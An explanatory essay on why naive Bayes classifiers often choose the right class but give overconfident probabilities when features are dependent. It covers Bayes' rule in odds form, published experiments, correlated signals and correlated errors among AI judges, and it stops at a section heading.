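# Why naive Bayes classifiers rank well but are overconfident when features are dependent

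## Naive Bayes, dependence, ranking and calibration

A naive Bayes classifier sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. For each class, it multiplies the overall frequency of the class by the frequency of each observed feature within that class, then picks the class with the largest product. This multiplication is correct only if the features are independent of one another within each class. The classifier is called "naive" because it assumes they are, which is seldom true in real data. When two words in an email belong to the same stock phrase, for example, the classifier uses the same information twice, an error known as double counting.

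Naive Bayes often picks the right class even when features clearly depend on one another, which Domingos and Pazzani (1997) set out to explain in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*. However, its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) adds a correction step to its naive Bayes models to address this.

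A juror who weighs a DNA match and then an eyewitness account, or a forecaster who works through a list of arguments, reasons like a naive Bayes classifier if he or she treats each item as wholly new information. The classes are the rival hypotheses, and the features are the items of evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, to take the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), has 7 chances in 12. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

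posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E given the hypothesis H. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. Many writers call the ratio a Bayes factor when H is compared with one particular rival hypothesis.

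Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, apply the rule to a crime on an island. Fred is one of 1,001 people who could have left the DNA at the scene, so the prior odds that it is his are 1 to 1,000. His profile matches the partial profile from the scene, which about one person in 100 shares. A match is certain if the DNA is Fred's and has a probability of 1/100 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The posterior odds are therefore 1 to 10, which means that despite the strong evidence, the probability that the DNA is Fred's is only about 9%.

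### The naive Bayes formula

With several items of evidence, E₁ to Eₙ, a naive Bayes classifier computes a score for every hypothesis:

score of H = P(H) × P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H) × … × P(Eₙ | H)

Naive Bayes chooses the hypothesis with the highest score. To obtain probabilities, it divides each score by the sum of all the scores. Training is counting, since P(E₁ | H) is the share of training cases in class H that show the feature. Elkan (1997) points out in *Naive Bayesian Learning* that each feature value of each training example adds to exactly one count, so training time grows in proportion to the data.

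When there are two hypotheses, dividing one score by the other gives the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

where LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first item, and so on. Suppose that half of all emails in some inbox are fraudulent, so the prior odds are even, and that a new email has three features. It mentions an invoice, which 40% of fraudulent and 20% of legitimate emails do: a likelihood ratio of 2. It comes from an unknown sender, as do 60% of fraudulent and 20% of legitimate emails: a ratio of 3. And it uses the recipient's full name, which is true of 30% of fraudulent and 60% of legitimate emails: a ratio of 1/2. The product is 1 × 2 × 3 × 1/2 = 3. The odds of fraud are 3 to 1, or 75%.

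Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for the prior and one for each feature:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

In base-2 logarithms, the email's sum is 0 + 1 + 1.58 − 1 = 1.58, the logarithm of 3. Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* recommends this scale for thinking about the strength of evidence, because a given likelihood ratio moves the log odds by the same amount from any starting point. The change in probability depends on where it starts. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 50% to 80%, a second raises it to 94%, and a third to 98.5%.

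The sign of the sum determines which of the two hypotheses the classifier favors, and the sum's distance from zero determines how confident the classifier is. An error in the sum can change the distance a great deal without changing the sign.

### Conditional independence

The formula is exact when the items of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that someone who already knows which hypothesis is true learns nothing about one item from another. In symbols, for two items:

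P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

The same equation must hold given each rival hypothesis. Plain independence is the corresponding property when the true hypothesis is unknown, and neither property implies the other.

Suppose two people each walk past a bridge and separately tell a friend that it is closed. Their reports are dependent. After hearing the first, the friend should expect the second to agree, since a closed bridge would produce both. But if the friend already knew whether the bridge was closed, the first report would not help predict the second, because the two people make their mistakes separately. The reports are therefore conditionally independent given whether the bridge is closed, and multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct.

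Suppose neither person saw the bridge, and both read about it in the same neighbourhood chat. If the chat message is wrong, both reports are wrong. Even a friend who knew the true state of the bridge could predict one report from the other, so the reports are not conditionally independent.

(Coin tosses show the reverse case. Two fair tosses are independent in the plain sense. Given the hypothesis that both coins landed the same way up, either toss reveals the other.)

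Suppose the prior odds are even and the chat message has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of closure. The first report should move the friend to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The second report only repeats the first, so its ratio should be 1 and the odds should stay the same. Naive Bayes ignores the shared source, so it applies a ratio of 4 again and gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

Overlap is more often partial than complete, and the exact rule covers that too. The joint likelihood ratio of two items is the ratio of the first times the ratio of the second *given the first*. Fenton and Neil add an eyewitness to the DNA match. They assume the witness would identify the defendant with probability 0.5 if the prosecution's hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, a ratio of 5. If the witness knows nothing of the DNA test, the joint ratio is 100 × 5 = 500. If the witness has already heard about the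 match, the probabilities rise to 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The testimony still adds evidence, but its ratio falls to 3 and the joint ratio to 300. With the island's prior odds of 1 to 1,000, naive multiplication would give the prosecution's hypothesis a probability of 33%, when the correct figure is 23%.

### Three meanings of "ranks well"

The claim that naive Bayes ranks well can refer to three different achievements.

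Ranking well can mean that the classifier identifies the most probable class for a single case, called the *leading hypothesis*. Suppose a patient's symptoms make flu 50% likely, a cold 30% and pneumonia 20%. A classifier that returns 80%, 5% and 15% still has the right leading hypothesis, which is all that ordinary classification requires.

It can also mean that the classifier gets the full *ranking of hypotheses* right for one case. The output just described does not, because it puts pneumonia above a cold. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, in *Preference Learning*, call this task label ranking and treat classification as the version in which only the top place matters. A ranking can be scored by counting the pairs in the wrong order, which here is one pair out of three. With only two hypotheses, label ranking and classification are the same task, because putting the right hypothesis first also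 puts the other in its right place.

Ranking well can also mean putting *cases* in the right order. Here the hypothesis stays the same and the cases vary, as when a company sorts its customers by how likely each is to buy. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier call this instance ranking, and much of the machine-learning literature on naive Bayes and "ranking" is about this task alone. A classifier can do it well even if its probability estimates are poor. Zhang and Su (2004), in *Naive Bayesian Classifiers for Ranking*, give the example of two cases whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4. Estimates of 0.5 and 0.45 are inaccurate but still put the cases in the right order.

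A classifier can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Zhang and Su examine a class whose members have at least 8 of 25 yes-or-no features. Trained on every possible example, naive Bayes wrongly admits cases with six or seven of the features, yet it never ranks a non-member above a member. Its log odds rise with every extra feature, which keeps the ranking correct, but they become positive at six features instead of eight. Adding a constant to the log odds of every case can likewise change some classifications without changing the order. The log prior odds are such a constant, so, as Flach and Matsubara observe in *On classification, ranking, and probability estimation*, the prior odds do not affect the ranking, although they can easily decide which hypothesis has the higher posterior probability.

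A classifier can also predict the right class for every case but rank the cases wrongly. If two patients have flu with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a classifier returns 0.7 and 0.95, it correctly treats flu as the more likely diagnosis for both but ranks the second patient above the first.

In *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, Narasimhan and Agarwal note that, for two classes, a good probability model provides both a good classifier, with a cutoff of 0.5, and a good ranking of cases. But a good classifier does not necessarily provide good probabilities.

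### Calibration and the measures of error

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.7 to each of ten cases and is right about seven of them, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. A single case cannot show whether a probability such as 0.7 is calibrated, because the observed frequency for one case is always 0 or 1.

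Overconfidence is the form of miscalibration in which predicted probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the evidence warrants. For example, a classifier is overconfident if it assigns 95% probability to predictions that are right 70% of the time. With three or more classes, calibration can be defined more or less strictly. Lane distinguishes calibration of the top class only, of each class separately, and of all the class probabilities together. The last of these is the strictest, and it can matter for safety, where the right action may depend on the probability of an unlikely but severe outcome.

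Three measures recur in the research on naive Bayes, and each is sensitive to something different.

- **Zero-one loss** is 0 when the chosen class is right and 1 when it is wrong. A classifier that errs on 8 cases in 100 has an average loss of 0.08, whether it stated 51% or 99% for its choices.
- **Squared error** is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The average over many cases, with outcomes written as 0 or 1, is the Brier score. Theoretical work sometimes measures the gap from the true probability instead, which nobody can observe in practice.
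- **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. If the positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and the negatives 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while the Brier score depends on their values. Flach and Matsubara warn that the two measures are not directly comparable.

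A small example shows how far calibration can worsen while ranking stays the same. A data set has 20 cases, half of them positive, and one feature. Ten cases have the feature, and seven of those are positive. Ten lack it, and three of those are positive. Naive Bayes correctly assigns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Adding two exact copies of the feature under other names makes the classifier apply the same likelihood ratio three times (7/3 for cases with the feature, 3/7 for those without), and its probabilities move to 0.93 and 0.07.

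| | Feature counted once | Feature counted three times |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.93 and 0.07 |
| Zero-one loss (average) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Flach and Matsubara split the Brier score into calibration loss, which comes from assigning the wrong probability to a group of cases, and refinement loss, which comes from groups that mix positives with negatives. The copies add about 0.05 to the calibration loss. The refinement loss stays at 0.21 because the classifier separates the cases as well as before.

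This example favors naive Bayes because each case has only one real item of evidence, with nothing to contradict it. The fraudulent email had evidence on both sides, with likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 1/2. If the classifier counts the 3 twice, the odds of fraud rise from 3:1 to 9:1 and the probability from 75% to 90%, so fraud is still the leading hypothesis but the classifier is overconfident. If it counts the 1/2 three times, the odds fall to 3:4, or 43%, and the leading hypothesis becomes that the email is legitimate. The dispute is over whether, with the kinds of evidence that classifiers and people actually encounter, double counting mainly changes the order of the hypotheses or mainly the confidence in them.

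## The case that the leading hypothesis usually survives

In the early 1990s, researchers mostly used naive Bayes as a baseline that they expected better methods to beat, but it kept doing well. Langley, Iba and Thompson compared it with a decision tree in 1992 and found it more accurate on four of five data sets. Researchers who tried to improve it by allowing for dependence between features got mixed results.

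In their 1997 paper, Domingos and Pazzani argue that naive Bayes can do well despite dependence because dependence distorts the probabilities but often leaves the leading hypothesis unchanged. They first test two other explanations for its good results. The earlier comparisons used few data sets, so the results could be luck, or the data sets might have contained little dependence, in which case naive Bayes ought to do well.

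### The 1997 experiment

Domingos and Pazzani tested naive Bayes on 28 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learning methods. The data sets cover subjects such as heart disease, credit applications, chess endgames and voting records. They split each data set at random 20 times, each time training on two thirds of the cases and testing on the rest. They compared naive Bayes with C4.5, which builds a decision tree; PEBLS, which compares a new case with stored examples; and CN2, which learns if-then rules. Unlike naive Bayes, all three can respond to combinations of features.

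| | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | PEBLS | CN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 79.1% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Data sets where naive Bayes did better / worse | | 19 / 9 | 16 / 11 | 20 / 8 |
| The same, statistically significant differences only | | 12 / 8 | 12 / 6 | 16 / 6 |

The results behind the averages vary widely by data set. On a small data set about labor contracts, naive Bayes was right 91.3% of the time and C4.5 78.1%. On chess endgames, C4.5 reached 99.2% and naive Bayes only 88.0%. On a data set of post-operative patients, naive Bayes scored 64.7%, less than the 71.2% from always guessing the most common class.

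To find out whether the data contained dependence, Domingos and Pazzani measured it for each pair of features:

D(A, B | class) = H(A | class) + H(B | class) − H(A and B | class)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a feature's value remains once the class is known. If two features are independent given the class, their separate uncertainties add up to their joint uncertainty, so D is zero. If they are dependent, the joint uncertainty is smaller than that sum, so D is positive.

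Many of the data sets contained a lot of dependence, but the amount was only weakly related to how well naive Bayes did. Naive Bayes beat all three rivals on echocardiogram data, where the average dependence (D) was 0.450. It came last on chess endgames and voting records, where the averages were 0.015 and 0.052. Across the data sets, average dependence explained 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's lead over C4.5 (R² = 0.04) and even less of the variation in its lead over PEBLS and CN2.

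The dependence measure is crude because it covers only pairs of features and tends to run high in small data sets, where features can look related by chance. A more serious limitation is that the experiment only compares learners with each other. Nobody knows the true class probabilities for the patients in the heart-disease data, so we can't check how often double counting moved naive Bayes away from the truly most probable class. If dependence lowered naive Bayes's accuracy by five points and a shortage of data lowered C4.5's by seven, naive Bayes would still be more accurate.

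### One feature counted twice

Domingos and Pazzani compare naive Bayes with the correct answer in a small example with two equally common classes, + and −, and three features, A, B and C. A and C are independent given the class, but B is an exact copy of A. A correct analysis ignores B, whereas naive Bayes in effect counts A twice.

Let p be the probability of + given A alone, and q the probability of + given C alone. The correct rule chooses + when

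pq > (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1 − p

Naive Bayes squares A's contribution, so it chooses + when

p²q > (1 − p)²(1 − q), which simplifies to q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Suppose A favours + with p = 0.7. The correct rule chooses + if q is above 0.30, while naive Bayes chooses + if q is above about 0.16. They agree unless q falls between these thresholds. If q is 0.25, the true probability of + is 44%, but naive Bayes estimates it at 64% and chooses the wrong class.

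The two rules choose different classes only when A and C favor opposite classes and C shifts the log odds more than A does, but less than twice as much. If C shifts them less than A, both rules choose the class A favors. If C shifts them more than twice as much, both choose the class C favors, even though naive Bayes counts A twice.

Domingos and Pazzani plot both thresholds on a square, with p on one axis and q on the other, and call the regions between the curves narrow. Their area is easy to work out. For p above 1/2, the gap between the thresholds is

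(1 − p) − (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Between p = 1/2 and p = 1, the first term integrates to 1/8 and the second to (1 − ln 2)/4, so the area of this region is (ln 2)/4 − 1/8. There is a matching region for p below 1/2, which brings the total to

(ln 2)/2 − 1/4 ≈ 0.097

If all combinations of p and q were equally likely, counting A twice would change the leading hypothesis in about 9.7% of them. These changes occur only when A and C conflict, which happens in half of all combinations, so the rate among conflicting cases is about 19%.

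The changes also happen only in fairly close calls. Counting A twice adds its log odds to the total one extra time, which can reverse a correct verdict only if that verdict's log odds are smaller than A's. With p = 0.7, naive Bayes therefore never rejects a class whose true probability is above 70%.

This example favors naive Bayes because it has only one surplus copy, and more copies would widen the region of disagreement. Real problems also don't spread p and q evenly over the square, so the rate in a particular field could be much higher or lower than 9.7%.

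### The theorem and the "half the volume" corollary

Domingos and Pazzani illustrate how naive Bayes can estimate a probability badly and still choose well. Suppose the true probability of class + is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates it as 0.99. The squared error is large, about 0.23, but + is the more probable class, so naive Bayes has made the best available choice.

Their Theorem 1 puts this in general form. Let p now be the true probability of + given all the features of a case, and let r and s be the naive Bayes scores for + and −. Naive Bayes makes the best possible choice for that case if and only if

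- p ≥ 1/2 and r ≥ s, or
- p ≤ 1/2 and r ≤ s.

The condition is that the more probable class must get the higher score. This nearly restates what it means to choose well, and according to a note in the paper, the theorem holds for any classifier that compares two such scores. The theorem is still useful because its condition requires neither independence nor accurate values of r and s.

Domingos and Pazzani then try to measure how often the condition holds. In a corollary, they treat p, r and s as the coordinates of a point in space and show that the condition is true in exactly half the volume of possible points. The probabilities themselves are correct only on the line where r = p and s = 1 − p, which has no volume. They conclude that naive Bayes predicts the most likely class optimally under a broad range of conditions that violate independence.

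However, the corollary lets p vary freely, whatever the values of r and s. If p is unrelated to these scores, a coin toss also picks the more probable class half the time, as does a rule that always answers + or one that chooses the class with the lower naive Bayes score. The corollary therefore shows that independence is unnecessary for a correct choice, but it gives no reason to think that correct choices are common. That depends on how closely r and s track p in actual problems.

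The paper identifies some problems where naive Bayes always chooses correctly despite dependence. One kind is a conjunction, a class whose members must meet every condition on a list. Suppose a document is valid only if it has two signatures, and the four possible combinations of present and missing signatures are equally common. Among invalid documents, a third have the first signature and a third have the second, but none have both, so the signatures are dependent.

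For a document with both signatures, naive Bayes computes these scores:

- valid: 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4
- invalid: 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/12

It correctly chooses "valid". If a signature is missing, the score for "valid" is zero and it correctly chooses "invalid". Domingos and Pazzani prove the same result for conjunctions of any length, and for disjunctions, where meeting any one condition is enough. (The probabilities are still wrong. Naive Bayes gives the document with both signatures a 75% chance of being valid when the true figure is 100%, so here dependence makes it underconfident.)

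### Why errors might not flip the choice

Zhang (2004), in *The Optimality of Naive Bayes*, calls this explanation "superficial". Suppose the true probability of + is 0.9 and dependence leads naive Bayes to report 0.6. The error doesn't affect zero-one loss, because + is still the more probable class. But dependence could instead have moved the estimate to 0.4, which would have changed the choice. The theorem covers both outcomes and gives no reason to expect the harmless one. Rish, in *An empirical study of the naive Bayes classifier*, similarly objects that the explanation is too general to be informative. Zhang's own answer depends on whether the overlap favours one class over the other.

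The objection seems right. Theorem 1 explains how naive Bayes can choose well with bad probabilities, and the 28 data sets suggest that it often chooses reasonably well, but neither gives the rate at which the correct choice survives. Measuring that rate requires problems whose true probabilities are known.

Rish used simulated problems of this kind and assumed unlimited data, so that any error had to come from the independence assumption. In one set of simulations, one feature was a noisy function of another, with each value of the first linked to a different value of the second. Naive Bayes matched the best possible classifier both when the features were fully independent and when one completely determined the other. It did worst in between, but its average error rate was still less than about one percentage point above the optimum. Full duplication did no harm because, as in the earlier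 20-case example, there was no conflicting evidence.

Naive Bayes does worse on less orderly problems. *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features* (Kuncheva, 2006) tested it on 10,000 random problems with two yes-or-no features and two classes. Naive Bayes was less accurate than the optimal classifier in about 32% of them, although its error rate was only 1.35 percentage points higher on average. With three features and equally common classes, it chose the wrong class for at least one of the eight possible combinations of feature values in about 92% of the problems, and the average gap in error rate grew to 5.6 points.

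These gaps understate how often the leading hypothesis changes. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, choosing the wrong class raises the expected error rate for that case by only two points. An average gap of 5.6 points therefore means that the leading hypothesis changed in at least 5.6% of cases, and probably in considerably more. But random problems are a severe test, because people who choose features for a real classifier usually pick ones that are individually informative, and random distributions don't favor such features.

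The choice of features can affect naive Bayes's accuracy even when the information stays the same. *Optimal Projections for Classification with Naive Bayes* (2024) gives an example with two measurements that are independent within each class when the axes point in the right direction. With those axes, naive Bayes comes close to the lowest possible error rate of about 24%. Rotating the axes by 22.5 degrees loses no information but makes the measurements dependent, and standard naive Bayes then performs poorly.

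### Small samples

Domingos and Pazzani have another explanation for the success of naive Bayes, based on the amount of training data. Besides noise in the data, a classifier's error has two parts. *Bias* is the systematic error that would remain even with unlimited data, and *variance* is the error that comes from what a particular training sample happens to contain.

Naive Bayes has high bias because its independence assumption is usually false, but low variance because it has few parameters to estimate. With 20 yes-or-no features and two classes, it has 41 parameters. The full joint distribution of the class and features has about 2.1 million, and most of the combinations would never appear in a training set of ordinary size.

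Under squared error, bias and variance both always add to the expected error. The statistician Jerome Friedman showed in 1996 that under zero-one loss, bias does no harm if it leaves the estimate on the correct side of 50%. Variance can still do harm, because it may move an estimate across 50% in one training sample and not in another. If the bias of naive Bayes mostly leaves the estimate on the correct side, its low variance gives it an advantage over more flexible methods.

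Domingos and Pazzani tested this on artificial problems with 16, 32 or 64 yes-or-no features. Each problem defined its positive class with 128 rules of about eight conditions each, the kind of structure that C4.5 can learn but naive Bayes cannot. They generated 100 problems for each combination of feature count and training-set size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 examples.

Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5 with up to about 1,000 examples, and C4.5 was more accurate on larger samples. With more features, C4.5 needed more examples to overtake naive Bayes. Ron Kohavi had noticed a similar pattern in real data in 1996, with naive Bayes tending to do better on data sets of hundreds to thousands of examples and C4.5 on larger ones.

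These simulations also show that beating another learner reveals little about double counting. The problems contained no noise, so the correct class was certain in every case. Even with unlimited data, naive Bayes's leading hypothesis would have been wrong in about 30–35% of cases. It won on small samples because C4.5 did worse, with an error rate near 50% on the smallest.

Low variance also helps only when the numbers must be estimated from a sample. It does not justify multiplying two likelihood ratios that are already known to overlap.

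### Repairing the dependence

If dependence were the main source of wrong choices, removing the strongest dependence should improve accuracy the most. Domingos and Pazzani tested this by joining two features into one, whose values are the possible combinations of the original two. Joining stops naive Bayes from double counting that pair. They compared choosing the pair by the strength of its dependence with choosing it by how much joining improved accuracy on held-out training cases.

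| | No joining | Most dependent pair joined | Pair chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames | 86.8% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| Mushrooms | 94.0% | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| Artificial problem with six features | 92.8% | 90.1% | 96.9% |

In the artificial problem, joining the two most dependent features made naive Bayes less accurate, while joining the least dependent pair improved accuracy the most. How strongly two features depend on each other is evidently a poor guide to how much that dependence harms the choice of class.

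Some problems do require joining features, though. In "exclusive or", a case is positive if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature is informative alone, and naive Bayes was 46.1% accurate, slightly worse than guessing. Joining the two relevant features raised this to 100%.

Such repairs had mixed results in the 1990s, which seemed to support the view that dependence does little harm to classification. Later methods did better. Webb, Boughton and Wang (2005), in *Not So Naive Bayes*, identify two that achieved remarkably low error rates by weakening the independence assumption but required considerable computation. As an alternative, they propose averaging many classifiers that each allow a limited form of dependence. Stephens, Flores Huerta and Ruíz Linares (2017), in *When is the Naive Bayes approximation not so naive?*, also report that several of these extensions improve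 significantly on naive Bayes. If allowing for dependence reduces classification errors, ignoring it must have caused some of them.

### Ranking cases

For some purposes it hardly matters whether the leading hypothesis survives. Stephens and colleagues give the example of high-risk patients who make up about 1% of a population and account for about 30% of its healthcare costs. Few patients have strong enough evidence to make "high risk" more probable than not, so "low risk" leads for almost everyone, with or without double counting. A health service needs to rank the patients from highest risk to lowest.

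Zhang and Su tested naive Bayes on this kind of task in 2004, using 15 UCI data sets and measuring the results by AUC. They compared it with C4.4, a version of C4.5 that other researchers had adapted to produce better rankings. C4.4 doesn't prune the tree as C4.5 does, and it smooths the probabilities at the leaves. Naive Bayes had an average AUC of 90.36 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 85.25 for C4.4. By Zhang and Su's count, naive Bayes did better on eight data sets, tied on three and did worse on four.

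Naive Bayes's average lead over C4.4 drops from 5.1 points to 3.7 without the labor contracts data set, which has only 57 cases. Naive Bayes scored 95.73 on it and C4.4 scored 70.67. Naive Bayes also lost clearly on some data sets, including voting records, where it scored 95.26 and C4.4 scored 100.

Zhang and Su explain that decision trees are at a disadvantage in ranking because a tree gives every case on the same branch the same probability, so it cannot order those cases. A larger tree has more branches, but each contains fewer training cases, which makes its probability less reliable. Naive Bayes can give almost every combination of features its own score, which allows up to about a million different scores with 20 yes-or-no features. Some of its advantage in the experiment may therefore come from the limitations of trees and have little to do with tolerance for dependence.

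Zhang and Su also look for a theoretical reason why naive Bayes should rank cases well. They prove that it ranks a positive case correctly if features are dependent only because some are exact copies of others, and the case has the value that most positive cases have for every feature. Counting a copied feature again multiplies that case's score by at least as much as any other case's, so no other case can overtake it. This condition is narrow, since many positive cases will have an unusual value for at least one feature.

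They also offer a more general argument, which resembles the "half the volume" corollary. It treats the errors in the naive Bayes scores of a positive and a negative case as independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The positive case then gets the higher score more than half the time. If the true probabilities of the two combinations of features, given the positive class, differ by 0.5, their formula gives a 72% chance of the right order (the paper prints 78%). But differences that large are rare. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, with an average probability of about 0.001 each, and a difference of 0.001 raises the chance of the right order only to about 50.05%.

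*Federated Learning with Discriminative Naive Bayes Classifier* (2025) describes the accuracy of naive Bayes as frequently competitive and lists its ability to work with relatively little data as an advantage. In ranking, however, naive Bayes has lost its lead to modern methods. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 classifiers on 30 real tasks with roughly 500 to 50,000 cases each. When the classifiers were ranked by AUC, with 1 as the best place, naive Bayes averaged 15.1, about the same as logistic regression, another old and simple method, at 15.3. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and so avoid most of the ties that limited C4.4, averaged 9.1. The best method, TabICL, averaged 2.8.

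Manokhin also ranks the classifiers by calibration. There naive Bayes had the worst average place of all 21, at 18.3.

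## The case that confidence takes the damage

If double counting multiplied every case's log odds by the same number greater than 1, it would harm only calibration. The probabilities would move toward 0 and 1, but the sign of the log odds and the order of the cases would stay the same.

### Repeating all the evidence

With even prior odds, counting one piece of evidence k times multiplies the log odds by k. In the earlier 20-case example, k was 3, which raised the probability from 70% to 93%.

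*An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010), a tutorial on models for labeling text and other data, describes the same effect in a data set where every feature appears twice. Each term in the sum of log likelihood ratios doubles, so the sum doubles too, even if some terms are positive and others negative. The fraudulent email had likelihood ratios of 2, 3 and 1/2, which made fraud 75% likely. Counting all three items twice gives odds of 4 × 9 × 1/4 = 9 to 1, or 90%, so the email is still classified as fraud. Double counting changed that email's classification earlier only because it repeated the 1/2 and not the other two ratios.

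*Over Confidence in Naive Bayes*, an online exercise, has readers prove that the result also holds for more than two hypotheses. With equal priors, repeating every feature squares every hypothesis's score. If each score is written as a fraction of the highest one, squaring leaves the leader at 1 and shrinks every fraction below 1, so the leader's share of the total grows and the order stays the same. For example, if a patient's symptoms support flu, a cold and pneumonia at 50%, 30% and 20%, counting each symptom twice gives 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and counting each three times gives 78.1%, 16.9% and 5.0%.

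### Equally correlated signals

Most real evidence overlaps only in part. A simple model of partial overlap has n signals, such as n experts' readings of the same situation. Each signal follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. Its mean is δ if the hypothesis H is true and 0 if H is false. Every pair of signals has correlation ρ, whether or not H is true. The errors in two signals are unrelated if ρ is 0 and identical if ρ is 1.

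For a single signal x, dividing one bell curve by the other and taking the natural logarithm gives

log likelihood ratio = δ(x − δ/2)

Naive Bayes adds up n of these terms. If m is the average of the signals, the sum is

naive log likelihood ratio = nδ(m − δ/2)

The correct calculation also depends only on m. H shifts all the signals equally, so the differences between them look the same whether or not H is true. What the correlation changes is the reliability of the average. The average of n independent signals has a variance of 1/n. With correlation, the variance of the sum includes n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ, and dividing by n² gives the average a variance of [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The log likelihood ratio of a normal average is inversely proportional to its variance, so

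true log likelihood ratio = naive log likelihood ratio / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten signals and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Suppose the priors are even and naive Bayes gives odds of 1,000 to 1, or 99.9%. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.91, by 3.7 gives 1.87, so the correct odds are about 6.5 to 1, or 87%.

The divisor is always positive, so with even priors naive Bayes and the correct method favor the same hypothesis, however much the signals conflict. A prior that opposes the evidence can change this, because the formula shrinks only the evidence. Cases with the same number of signals also stay in the same order. Naive Bayes therefore has the same zero-one loss and AUC as the correct method, but it is poorly calibrated. With ten signals and a correlation of 0.3, H is true in 64% of the cases where naive Bayes gives it a 90% probability, and in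 78% of those where it gives 99%.

More signals make the overconfidence worse. In the table below, the priors are even, the correlation is 0.3 and every signal has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own.

| Signals | Naive odds | Correct odds | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 | 87% |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 7.9 to 1 | 89% |
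| 100 | about 10³⁰ to 1 | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |

The correct odds level off because n correlated signals are worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows, or 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use the same model in *Phantom Evidence* to explain why a large gallery of convincing AI outputs may be weak evidence that a method works. They calculate that if the correlation between trials is 0.1, 100 trials and 1,000 trials are both worth about ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already derived such upper bounds for sources with normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described them as "remarkably low".

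The exact division between choices and confidence depends on every signal shifting by the same amount. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) plots an example in which naive Bayes makes more errors as the correlation rises, while the error rate of a rule that uses the correlations falls toward zero. This can happen when H shifts some signals but not others. An unaffected signal can share noise with an informative one, and the better rule uses it to subtract that noise. Naive Bayes ignores the unaffected signal, so correlation can lead to more wrong choices as well as worse calibration.

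### Correlation among AI judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. They used five models with two prompt styles each, making ten judges, and compared the judges' votes with trusted answers on 1,133 pairs of responses. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so by the formula the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In 68 smaller groups of such judges, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28.

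The errors of more accurate judges were no more independent than those of less accurate ones. Three leading models from different companies averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, the three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Hossain and colleagues also tested how the correlation affects conclusions about which responses are better. They drew many random panels of 100 pairs from one category of questions. When they treated all 1,000 votes in a panel as independent, 79% of panels showed a statistically significant difference. When they treated each pair as a single observation, which allows for the shared errors, 52% did. In one panel, the difference was 2.03 standard errors from zero by the first method and 1.52 by the second, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. The same responses came out ahead by both methods in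 that panel, and only the certainty of the result differed.

However, an average correlation leaves out how the errors are distributed. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. The figure of 3.5 judges therefore measures lost information and does not predict how often the majority is right.

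### When naive Bayes is underconfident

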